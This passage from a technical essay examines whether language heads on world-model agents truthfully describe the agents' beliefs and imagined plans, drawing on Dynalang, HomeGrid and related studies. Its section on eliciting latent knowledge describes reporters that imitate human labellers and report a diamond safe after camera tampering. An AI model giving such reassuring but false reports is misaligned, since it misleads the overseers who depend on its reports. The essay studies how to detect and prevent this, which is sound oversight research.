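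Nasir and colleagues also tried labels based on the shortest path to the target and on straight-line distance, and the agents learned about as well as before, in some cases better. With these labels, "closer" in the trace means that the target is nearer, whereas with the critic's labels it means that the agent expects more reward than it did a step earlier. To interpret the word, an overseer would have to know which labels the engineers had used.

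### What a head can learn from the latent state alone

Most of STRAT's labels describe the world, so its head may describe the world too. The main argument that such a head describes the latent state instead is that the latent state is its only input.

Let s be the latent state, y the label, and q(y | s) the probability that the head gives to that label. The average cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

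average of −log q(y | s) = H(y | s) + average of KL[p(y | s) ‖ q(y | s)]

Here p(y | s) is how often label y occurs with state s in the training data, and H(y | s) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the state is known. The head can reduce only the KL term, which reaches zero when q equals p. For each state, an ideally trained head therefore outputs the frequencies of the labels that occurred with it. If two situations lead to the same latent state, the head must give the same output for both. Its output cannot vary with a fact that the state doesn't encode, even if every training label contained that fact.

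The argument holds with or without a stop-gradient. A stop-gradient leaves H(y | s) fixed, while under joint training the encoder can also lower H(y | s) by storing more of the information in the labels.

### A bottle that moves out of sight

Psychologists use a similar situation to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) describes the Sally-Anne experiment, in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to her own box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble, which depends on her belief, and where it really is. A simulator's labels give the answer only to the second question.

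In HomeGrid, suppose the agent reads that the bottle is in the living room and then spends 20 steps elsewhere. At step 12 the bottle jumps to the kitchen, but the agent isn't told. At HomeGrid's rate of movement, a bottle stays put for 20 steps 36 per cent of the time. For simplicity, I assume that a jump is equally likely to end in each of the three rooms. A bottle that has moved is then in the living room a third of the time, so the total probability for that room is 0.36 + 0.64/3, or 57 per cent.

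The table shows the percentage probability of each room. The fourth row assumes that hints between 1 and 40 steps old were equally common in training.

| | Kitchen | Dining room | Living room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact belief, given what the agent has observed | 21 | 21 | 57 |
| Ideal head, if the state holds the hint and its age | 21 | 21 | 57 |
| Ideal head, if the state holds the hint but not its age | 20 | 20 | 61 |
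| Ideal head, if the state has lost the hint | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The simulator's label here is "kitchen", but the head's most probable answer is "living room" as long as the state still holds the hint. Most training episodes that led to the same state had the bottle in the living room, and nothing in the state distinguishes this episode from those. So a head trained only on true labels can still produce a false sentence that matches the agent's belief. This is the best reason to think such heads do more than repeat their labels.

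In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define an answer as truthful if it is accurate about the world, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world. In the example, "living room" is honest but not truthful. They also prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent that is in a position to work out the answer, which this agent isn't.

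The sentence "the bottle is in the living room" also leaves out 43 per cent of the probability, so an overseer should look at the head's probabilities as well as its most probable words.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) reports an experiment of this kind. Trained agents with a five-by-five field of view moved through a grid maze and had to reach a subgoal before collecting the object they preferred. With probability 0.1, the other four objects swapped places when the agent reached the subgoal. A head on the agents' recurrent network, trained alongside the policy, output a probability distribution over each object's location. After a swap within view, agents became much less likely to return to the preferred object's old location, and the head's distribution changed. After a swap out of view, neither the next action nor the distribution changed.

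The result fits the argument, but it was guaranteed, because a swap that happens out of view doesn't change the network's input and so can't change either of its outputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the policy uses the location the head gives, and *Machine Theory of Mind* states that the reported beliefs do not cause the agents' actions. A more informative test would need situations in which the location the head gives could conflict with the policy's actions.

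### Where the text and the belief can differ

The head and the policy could disagree because p(y | s) is what an ideal reader could infer from the state, and the policy may not make the same inference. Suppose a jumping bottle lands in the kitchen 80 per cent of the time and in each other room 10 per cent of the time. From 18 steps after the hint, the kitchen is the most probable room. At 20 steps its probability is 51 per cent, against 42 per cent for the living room, so an ideal head would output "kitchen".

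This can happen even if the state contains only the hint and its age, because the head can store the pattern of jumps in its own weights. The policy may have learned just to walk to the room named in the hint. An overseer who took "kitchen" as the agent's belief would then predict the wrong route. Limiting the head's depth reduces this risk, as with any probe, but even a small head can learn that old hints often mean "kitchen".

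The text also depends on the data used to train the head. A head trained on the same agent in homes where objects never move would give the living room a probability of 100 per cent from the same state. Joint training has an advantage here because the head and the agent learn from the same experience. Anyone who adds a head later would have to train it on similar episodes, or its text would reflect what is likely in a different environment.

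A fixed vocabulary can also leave out things that the state holds, as it does in STRAT's trace, or its labels can name something that the state doesn't represent. STRAT's head always fills in the goal line, so if an agent hadn't worked out its goal, the head would fill in whatever goal was most common in training. Unless the labels include an option such as "unknown", the overseer gets a complete sentence whether or not the agent has worked out its goal.

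Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the agent and its developers use the same variables to describe the world. They acknowledge that it is hard even to define an honest answer about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

### Translating the state or imitating the labeller

Labels written by people bring a further problem, because people make mistakes that a model can learn to predict. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses this problem with an imaginary building that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. The video may show the diamond in place because it is safe, or because the actions replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video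 correctly, the model must represent the tampering in some way.

Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a second head, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the model's internal state. This is the same arrangement as a world model with an image decoder and a language head. Training uses only situations that people can judge with confidence. They describe two reporters that could result:

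- The *direct translator* converts the model's internal variables into human terms. If the model represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports which place that is.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video, and outputs that.

When people judge correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same loss, so the training data cannot distinguish them. When the camera would fool a person, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is safe.

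Errors in the labels make training more likely to produce the human simulator. Suppose a person watching HomeGrid labels 1,000 states and gets 10 wrong because they missed an object's move that the agent saw. A head that gives 99 per cent probability to the location where the agent believes the object is has a loss of about 0.01 on each correct label and 4.6 on each wrong one. The 10 wrong labels add 0.046 to its average loss, more than four times what the other 990 contribute. A head that also takes account of what the person could see avoids most of this loss, so training favours it.

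Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce such errors, including penalising an answer only when a person is sure it is worse than an alternative, and rechecking the few labels that influence training most. They consider these errors more manageable than the risk that gradient descent might find the human simulator even with perfect labels. If 10,000 labels were enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable.

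Dynalang's objective can cause the same problem without an annotator if the speech in its environment comes from people. Suppose a resident puts the bottle in the living room and leaves, and the agent then sees someone carry it to the kitchen. When the resident returns and starts to say "the bottle is in the", the best prediction of the next word is "living", because the resident didn't see the bottle move. A world model that tracks what the resident has seen would make this prediction while its state correctly places the bottle in the kitchen. As the model gets better at predicting speech, its completion shows less about where its own state places the bottle. HomeGrid avoids this problem because its hints come from the true state, although they can go out of date. The long-term aim Lin and colleagues describe is a household robot that hears people make remarks such as "we're out of milk",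 so the problem could arise there.

### Whether joint training favours the translator

Christiano and colleagues allow a solution to train the reporter together with the model or to add it afterwards. In an appendix, they warn that sharing parameters between the two may bias the reporter towards imitating people. A model that predicts a world containing people needs to model their behaviour well, and the reporter could reuse this ability to work out what a person would say. They consider such reuse "almost inevitable" under joint training. They don't make it their central worry, because a reporter could learn to imitate people without any help from the model.

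Joint training adds a risk in an agent as small as Dynalang. The agent's world contains no people, so at first its state has no record of what a labeller has seen. With a stop-gradient, the head could imitate the labeller only as far as the state happened to contain clues to the labeller's view. Joint training removes this limit, because the encoder can reduce the language loss by storing where the labeller thinks the bottle is. The state may then contain both the location the labels depend on, which the head would read, and the location the reward depends on, which the policy would use. The sentences would be easy to decode and accurate about part of the state, but they would misdescribe what the agent acts on.

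Joint training could also make translation easier. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated reporters, on the assumption that translating a few concepts is simpler than imitating human reasoning. They reject this as a general solution because a large model may represent the world so differently from people that translation becomes more complicated than imitation. Joint training can change the model as well as the reporter, so it might keep the state in a form that is simple to translate. Facts are easier to read from STRAT's states, which suggests that this is possible in small agents with accurate labels. But none of these studies compares joint training with a stop-gradient when the labeller makes systematic mistakes. Whether joint training helps probably depends mostly on the labels, since it strengthens whatever in the state helps to predict them.

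The closest proposal to training both from the start is to train a series of increasingly capable models, each with a reporter that differs only slightly from the one before. The hope is that translation is the easiest solution for the first, simple model and that later reporters keep it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of the 197 proposals submitted to a competition on the problem, objects that a model may develop a new way of predicting that has nothing in common with its old one. The old translation doesn't cover the new method, so imitating people may be the simplest way to answer questions about that part of the model. The reporter could then translate some of the state and imitate people for the rest.

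### Other ways to favour the translator

The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the model computes last, so Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters for reading late stages of the computation. In a Dreamer-style agent, the language head already reads the latent state rather than the decoded image. This gives little protection, because the image decoder produces the image from that same state, and the language head could in principle learn to do the same.

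Their own counterexample is more general. Suppose a thief first arranges for the camera to show a safe diamond and will steal it only if the camera works as planned. The model can then work out that people will see nothing wrong before it works out whether the theft takes place. A reporter rewarded for stopping early may learn to answer "safe" as soon as the model has established either that the diamond is safe or that it will look safe.

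Another proposal is to have the model hand part of its predictions to a system that reasons in human terms, so that honest descriptions become useful to the model. This resembles the strict mediation of Gao and colleagues, where later predictions depend on the text. The Alignment Research Center replies that the model could benefit from such a system without describing the world honestly. For example, it could describe an imaginary computer in the corner of the room running whatever calculation the model needs. This objection assumes a much more capable model than those Gao and colleagues trained, but the failure it describes is an extreme form of the leakage that affects named concepts.

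HomeGrid and STRAT already avoid the labeller's mistakes by training in simulation, where engineers can label the true state. The Alignment Research Center doubts that engineers can build simulations varied and realistic enough for this to work in general. If the model also trains on real data, a reporter that translates correctly in simulation might not do so in reality. Accurate sentences in a simulated kitchen are therefore only limited evidence that a household robot's sentences will be accurate in a real one.

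*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model during training how reliable the evaluation of each answer is. Users would then request the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve, in the hope that the model has learned how the approved answer changes as evaluation improves. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea, in which each label comes with a number rating the quality of its source. It objected that the model may simply learn how the labels were produced at each quality level, and behave unpredictably when given a number higher than any in the training data.

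The results of Friedl and colleagues apply to both joint training and later fine-tuning. They show that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will imitate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the training method may still produce an imitator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data and the method doesn't favor any of the agents that do equally well in training.

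This second result shows that imitation is possible, but not that it is likely. Real training methods are biased, for example towards functions that are simple to represent, and the theorem doesn't determine which reporter those biases favour. Friedl and colleagues also limit the result to feedback on an agent's behaviour, and they suggest future work on feedback from interpretability methods, which examine the agent's internals.

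Experimenters could test the effect of joint training directly in HomeGrid. A simulated labeller with a limited view would write the sentences, so it would sometimes miss moves that the agent saw. One agent would train jointly on these sentences, and a second would have a stop-gradient before its language head. In new episodes where only the agent saw the bottle move, the experimenters would check whether each head named the room where the labeller last saw the bottle or the room the agent then entered.

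Until such evidence exists, Christiano and colleagues advise training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as unsafe if any one of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails will most likely give the reassuring answer a person would have given, so a single warning deserves more weight than a majority that report no problem.

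## Whether descriptions hold for imagined futures

When a language head names the room where the agent is placing the bottle, it describes only the present. An overseer would often rather know what the agent is about to do and what it predicts will happen. Dynalang's actor chooses each action without first generating a rollout, but the actor and world model can generate one from any state, and the language head can decode text from each step. However, the head trains only on states that the encoder computed from real observations, so its descriptions may not hold for imagined states.

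### From observed to imagined states

Suppose the agent stands at the living-room door with the hint in memory, and an experimenter lets the model run ahead from there.

- At the door, the encoder computes z from the image, the token and h. The head receives the kind of input on which it trained.
- One step ahead, there is no image or token, so the model samples ẑ from its forecast. The recurrent part h still rests on real observations.
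- Two steps ahead, the model computes h from the sampled ẑ. The guess is now in both parts of the state, and the next forecast starts from it, so an error can persist or grow.

The two KL terms are meant to make this harmless by pulling the forecast and the encoder's code together. If they work, the imagined states the head receives are similar to observed ones.

They do this only indirectly. Averaged over the observations x that could come next, the gap they reduce has two parts:

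average KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] = I(z; x | h) + KL[q̄(z | h) ‖ p(z | h)]

Here q̄ is the encoder's distribution averaged over those observations. The mutual information I measures what the new observation adds, so it remains even when the forecast is perfect. Only the last term measures how far imagined states differ from observed ones, but the floor of 1 applies to the sum. Training can therefore stop once the forecast gives the right answer a probability of 37 per cent, as in the example of the hint about the bottle's room, and 63 per cent of imagined states would then be wrong.

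The KL terms also compare forecasts with codes only one step ahead, starting from an h computed from real observations. The loss that Lin and colleagues use does not directly train forecasts built on earlier forecasts, such as the tenth in a row, and it does not train the language head on any forecast.

Dynalang's text is also hard to use for imagined states. To get a useful sentence, the overseer feeds in a prefix such as "the bottle is in the", and each word must pass through the encoder, which also expects an image. An imagined state has no real image, so the experimenter would have to invent one, and feeding it in with the prefix would alter the state being described.

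### What drift costs a decoder

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, measured this problem in a system much simpler than an agent. Their world model predicts a chaotic wave, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, from a single snapshot. In the standard version, the decoder trains only on latent states at most one step from an observation. The alternative also decodes a whole rollout during training:

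L_RDR = (1/K) Σₖ ‖D(ẑₜ₊ₖ) − uₜ₊ₖ‖²

where D is the decoder, u is the true wave and K is 128 steps. Both versions have 193,568 parameters. The standard model predicted for 3.87 time units before its error reached half the wave's normal variation, and the alternative for 6.97.

Some of the gain came from latent states that drifted less, and some from the decoder. When the two models' imagined states were equally far from the true ones, the new decoder still made smaller errors (0.28 against 0.38 at one of the distances tested). The standard model's decoder failed early even though that model had a loss, which Dynalang lacks, that pulls entire rollouts towards the encoder's states. But the standard model's latent states are not random samples and it has no KL terms, so the size of the effect may not carry over to Dynalang.

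The same remedy has a side effect on descriptions when the environment is random. Suppose the agent is about to enter the kitchen, where the bottle is equally likely to be on the table or the counter. A rollout has to sample one of them, say the table. If training pairs that imagined state with a sentence about what later happened, the sentence will mention the counter half the time, whichever place the rollout sampled. The head therefore learns to give both places equal probability, which is a fair forecast but doesn't describe that rollout.

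Engineers can therefore train the head on either observed or imagined states. Training on observed states teaches it to describe the details of a state, but the inputs it receives in rollouts are then unfamiliar. Those inputs become familiar if it trains on imagined states, but it then learns to describe what tends to happen in reality instead of the details of the state. Both approaches have produced working systems.

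### Two systems that put plans into words

*Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) presents Somniloquy, which adds a Transformer to a DreamerV3 agent. The Transformer translates a sequence of latent states into a description of what the agent does and how its surroundings change. It trains on observed states, with target sentences from a rule-based narrator that has access to the simulator's true state. After training, it translates imagined plans before the agent acts.

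In deterministic environments, the translations accurately described what happened when the agent carried out the plan. In random environments, the translations of many rollouts together approximated the real dynamics. Barker and Leonetti also trained the system with and without a stop-gradient before the Transformer. The translations were about equally good either way, so in these experiments joint training, without the stop-gradient, was not necessary to make the agent's plans describable, though it could improve the agent's performance at its task.

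They also used the translations as a reward, training a policy inside the world model to reach imagined states whose translations matched a goal like one a user might type. The policy performed about as well as an agent with access to the true reward for that goal. Bad translations would tend to lead the policy to the wrong states, so this is good indirect evidence that the translations were accurate in the ways that mattered for the goal.

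*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes FOREWARN, which trains on imagined states. A robot arm has to pick up a cup or a bag of crisps, and a separate policy proposes several movements. A frozen DreamerV3 world model predicts 64 future latent states for each movement, and a fine-tuned language model with 11 billion parameters describes the outcome. The researchers wrote the training descriptions by hand from the camera recordings. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that matched the true outcome.

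| What the language model received | Cup | Bag |
|---|---|---|
| Latent states computed from the real future | 92 | 77 |
| Imagined latent states | 87 | 75 |
| The current image and the planned movement as numbers | 37 | 36 |
| Images of the real future (GPT-4o, not fine-tuned) | 61 | 43 |
| Images decoded from imagined states (GPT-4o, not fine-tuned) | 36 | 33 |

Descriptions of imagined futures scored only 2 to 5 percentage points lower than descriptions of real ones, in a test of about 30 recordings per task. The same language model then chose among six movements by reading its own descriptions, so the text affected the action by design. Choosing this way raised success on three tasks from 10–30 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

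These scores measure how well the descriptions match what actually happens. Suppose the world model regularly imagines a firm grasp in situations where the cup slips. The language model could learn to write "the cup slips" whenever it receives that imagined state. Its descriptions would then forecast the outcome more accurately but misreport what the world model predicted.

### The intervention gap

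A forecast can be accurate overall and still get the effect of an action wrong. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, separates overall accuracy from accuracy about the effects of actions with a three-stage audit. A model must pass each stage for the next stage's result to be meaningful.

- Capture: a simple probe tries to read a quantity, such as speed, from states that the model computes from real observations.
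- Real effect: the simulator carries out different actions from the same starting point, and the model encodes the results. The same probe has to detect the difference that the actions made.
- Propagation: the model predicts the results of the same actions without observing them. The probe's reading of the imagined states should show the same difference.

The main test concerned the torso speed of Cheetah, a simulated running animal, after five steps. It used LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from video without reward. Vakalis ran the same audit on PreJEPA, which predicts the features of a frozen image network, and on Finger Spin, a task in which a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge. The scores are R², where 1 is perfect and a negative score for an effect means the prediction is worse than assuming the action does nothing.

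| Task and model | Capture | Real effect | Imagined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel, 3 runs | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA, 5 runs | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel, 3 runs | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, LeWorldModel's states contained the current speed, but its predicted effects scored −3.36, which means their squared error was more than four times the baseline's. PreJEPA's predicted effects were close to zero, so it mostly failed to predict that the action would change anything. Every run in the table did worse on imagined outcomes than on real ones, but whether the failure was severe depended on the model, the task and even the random seed. The probe was also weak on Cheetah, where it explained at most a fifth of the variation in LeWorldModel's real effects.

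In LeWorldModel's imagined states, the overall predicted change pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the change that encodes speed was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and almost unrelated to the real effect. Both can be true when speed is a small part of the total change. For example, if the real change is (10, 1) and the predicted change is (10, −2), where the second number is speed, the cosine is 0.96, yet the predicted effect on speed has the wrong sign and twice the size.

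### A correct sentence about the wrong future

Vakalis's study contains no language, but a language head would face the same three stages, and naming the current speed correctly would pass only the first. Suppose Cheetah is running at 5.0 metres per second. In reality, a push with the back leg would bring it to 5.2 and a push with the front leg to 4.9, but the model imagines 4.8 for the back leg and 5.3 for the front. The sentence "it is running at about 5 metres per second" is true of both real outcomes and faithful to both imagined ones. If the head gave decimals, its sentences would still be faithful to the imagined states, but using them to choose the faster push would select the wrong leg.

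The same thing could happen with the bins in HomeGrid, which the agent can disable by trying to open them the wrong way. If the agent imagines that pressing the pedal opens the bin, a faithful head describes the imagined state as "the bin is open", which correctly explains why the agent presses the pedal. But if this bin opens by lifting, the description is false as a prediction, and an overseer who relied on it would let the agent disable the bin.

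Choosing among plans makes such errors more likely in the plan that the agent prefers. If ten plans are equally good and the model's predictions err at random, the agent picks the plan whose predicted outcome is most overrated, and the head describes that outcome. Vakalis's results on TD-MPC2, a family of planning agents, suggest that the reward head may not catch this. Across five sizes of the agent on Cheetah, the average reward earned fell as errors in the predicted physical outcomes rose, but the error in predicted reward stayed small and nearly flat. These were related models tested on one task, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

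Vakalis also looked for current information in DreamerV3, whose design Dynalang shares. In all four models tested, simple probes could read the tested quantity from the posterior distribution's raw scores, from which the model samples z. They could not read it well enough from the sampled z, its most likely value, h, or h and the sample together. Using 1,024 samples did not close the gap.

Dynalang's language head and actor both read h and a single sample, the combination that failed in Vakalis's tests. An engineer could attach the head to the raw scores instead, but its descriptions might then include facts that never reach the actor. A rollout has no posterior, only the forecast, and Vakalis did not test whether Dreamer's forecasts hold the same information or predict the effects of actions correctly. The result is also limited to the tested quantities and simple probes, so a deeper head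 might recover more.

### Familiar states, false futures

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a reason to doubt that bad rollouts would produce garbled text. They trained Dreamer-style agents on four simulated movement tasks and added a decoder that outputs the body's physical position. Like a jointly trained language head, this decoder shaped the representation, but it made almost no difference to the agents' performance. They then generated 50-step rollouts and compared the decoded positions with the simulator's positions under the same actions.

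The position error grew during the rollouts, but the disagreement among five separately trained predictors, a standard measure of the model's uncertainty, did not. In rollouts that started from unusual states, disagreement began high and quickly fell to the level of ordinary states. Berger and colleagues explain this by a pull towards regions of the latent space that training had covered well. They measured the growing error and the low uncertainty, but their evidence for the pull is a set of two-dimensional plots, which they present as an observation. The model also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator.

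A language head would produce readable text from an imagined rollout even if the rollout were wrong, because the KL terms encourage imagined states to resemble the observed states on which the head trained. An imagined state can resemble observed states in general without being the one that the actions in the rollout lead to.

Disagreement is therefore a poor way to warn an overseer that a description may be wrong. Vakalis found that it ranked PreJEPA's errors fairly well when the actions resembled those of a trained policy (a rank correlation of 0.68) but not when they were random (0.03), and an overseer most needs the warning when an agent does something unusual.

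To isolate the problem, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, used a perfect representation of a pole balanced on a cart and added noise only to the predicted transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the reward fell. They also trained DreamerV3 on the task. When it received the physical state directly, its imagined states ten steps ahead accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the states it later computed from observations, compared with 64 per cent when it received images. Dynalang's actor learns from 15-step rollouts, and its observations are images and words.

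### Predicting in a space that already contains language

All the systems above learn a latent state and then attach words to it. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, an existing model trained to find videos that match a piece of text, and keeps it frozen. The model's vision encoder E turns a short clip into an array of vectors. Its readout B condenses such an array, or a sentence, into one vector. The cosine between a clip's vector and a sentence's vector measures how well the sentence fits the clip.

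The only new part is a predictor P. Given the current frame oₜ and a candidate movement a, it learns to produce the array that E would compute from the real future clip:

loss = ‖P(E(oₜ, R(a))) − E(oₜ:ₜ₊c)‖²

The renderer R draws the planned movement as pictures of the robot's arm against a black background, so the action enters as images. Training needs recorded video and movements but no sentences. To plan, the system scores each candidate by

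cost(a) = −cos(B(P(E(oₜ, R(a)))), B(instruction, E(oₜ)))

and carries out the one with the lowest cost.

Li and colleagues built a simulated test, WISER, in which the robot must place the right cube on the right picture, and the instruction may call for knowledge of animals, landmarks or numbers. The planner chooses among 12 recorded movements. On 288 tasks with new pictures and instructions, success depended on what the planner compared with the instruction:

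| What the planner scored | Success, per cent |
|---|---|
| The real future clip | 93 |
| The predicted array | 87 |
| A predicted summary vector, without the array | 61 |
| A generated video, encoded afterwards | 17 |
| The current frame and drawn arm, without prediction | 9 |

Scores were 6 percentage points lower when the system imagined the future instead of observing it. The predictor produces the whole clip in one step, so errors cannot build up from one forecast to the next as they do in Dreamer. Ten vision-language-action models, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, averaged 22 per cent on the new tasks. On a real robot arm, with predictors trained on other robot data, the system completed 55 of 60 picking and placing steps, compared with 52 for a planner that used a much larger commercial model to interpret the instructions.

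Imagined futures are easier to describe when anyone can score any sentence against them. Before the arm moves, an overseer could check whether "the robot puts the cube on the panda" or "the robot puts the cube on the dog" better matches the imagined future. No one has to choose a list of facts in advance, and the predictor never trains on sentences, so it cannot learn a labeller's habits.

However, the system only ranks the descriptions it is given, and one will rank highest even if all are wrong. The ranking also depends heavily on the embedding model. With a smaller version of the same model, success fell to 33 per cent even when the planner scored the real future. The predictor receives only the current frame and has no memory, so a bottle in another room cannot appear in its futures. By design, the choice of action depends on how well a predicted future matches the instruction, but it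 need not depend on any other sentence. "The arm passes over the glass" could fit a predicted clip well and have no effect on whether the robot chooses it.

In one test, matching actions to a sentence picked out the right object but was a poor guide to whether the action would work. The system was told to push a cube of a given colour and searched for the best place to end the push. Its scores were higher for the named cube for all three colours, and in 300 trials the robot never moved a different one. But only 153 of the chosen pushes moved the named cube by at least 3 centimetres.
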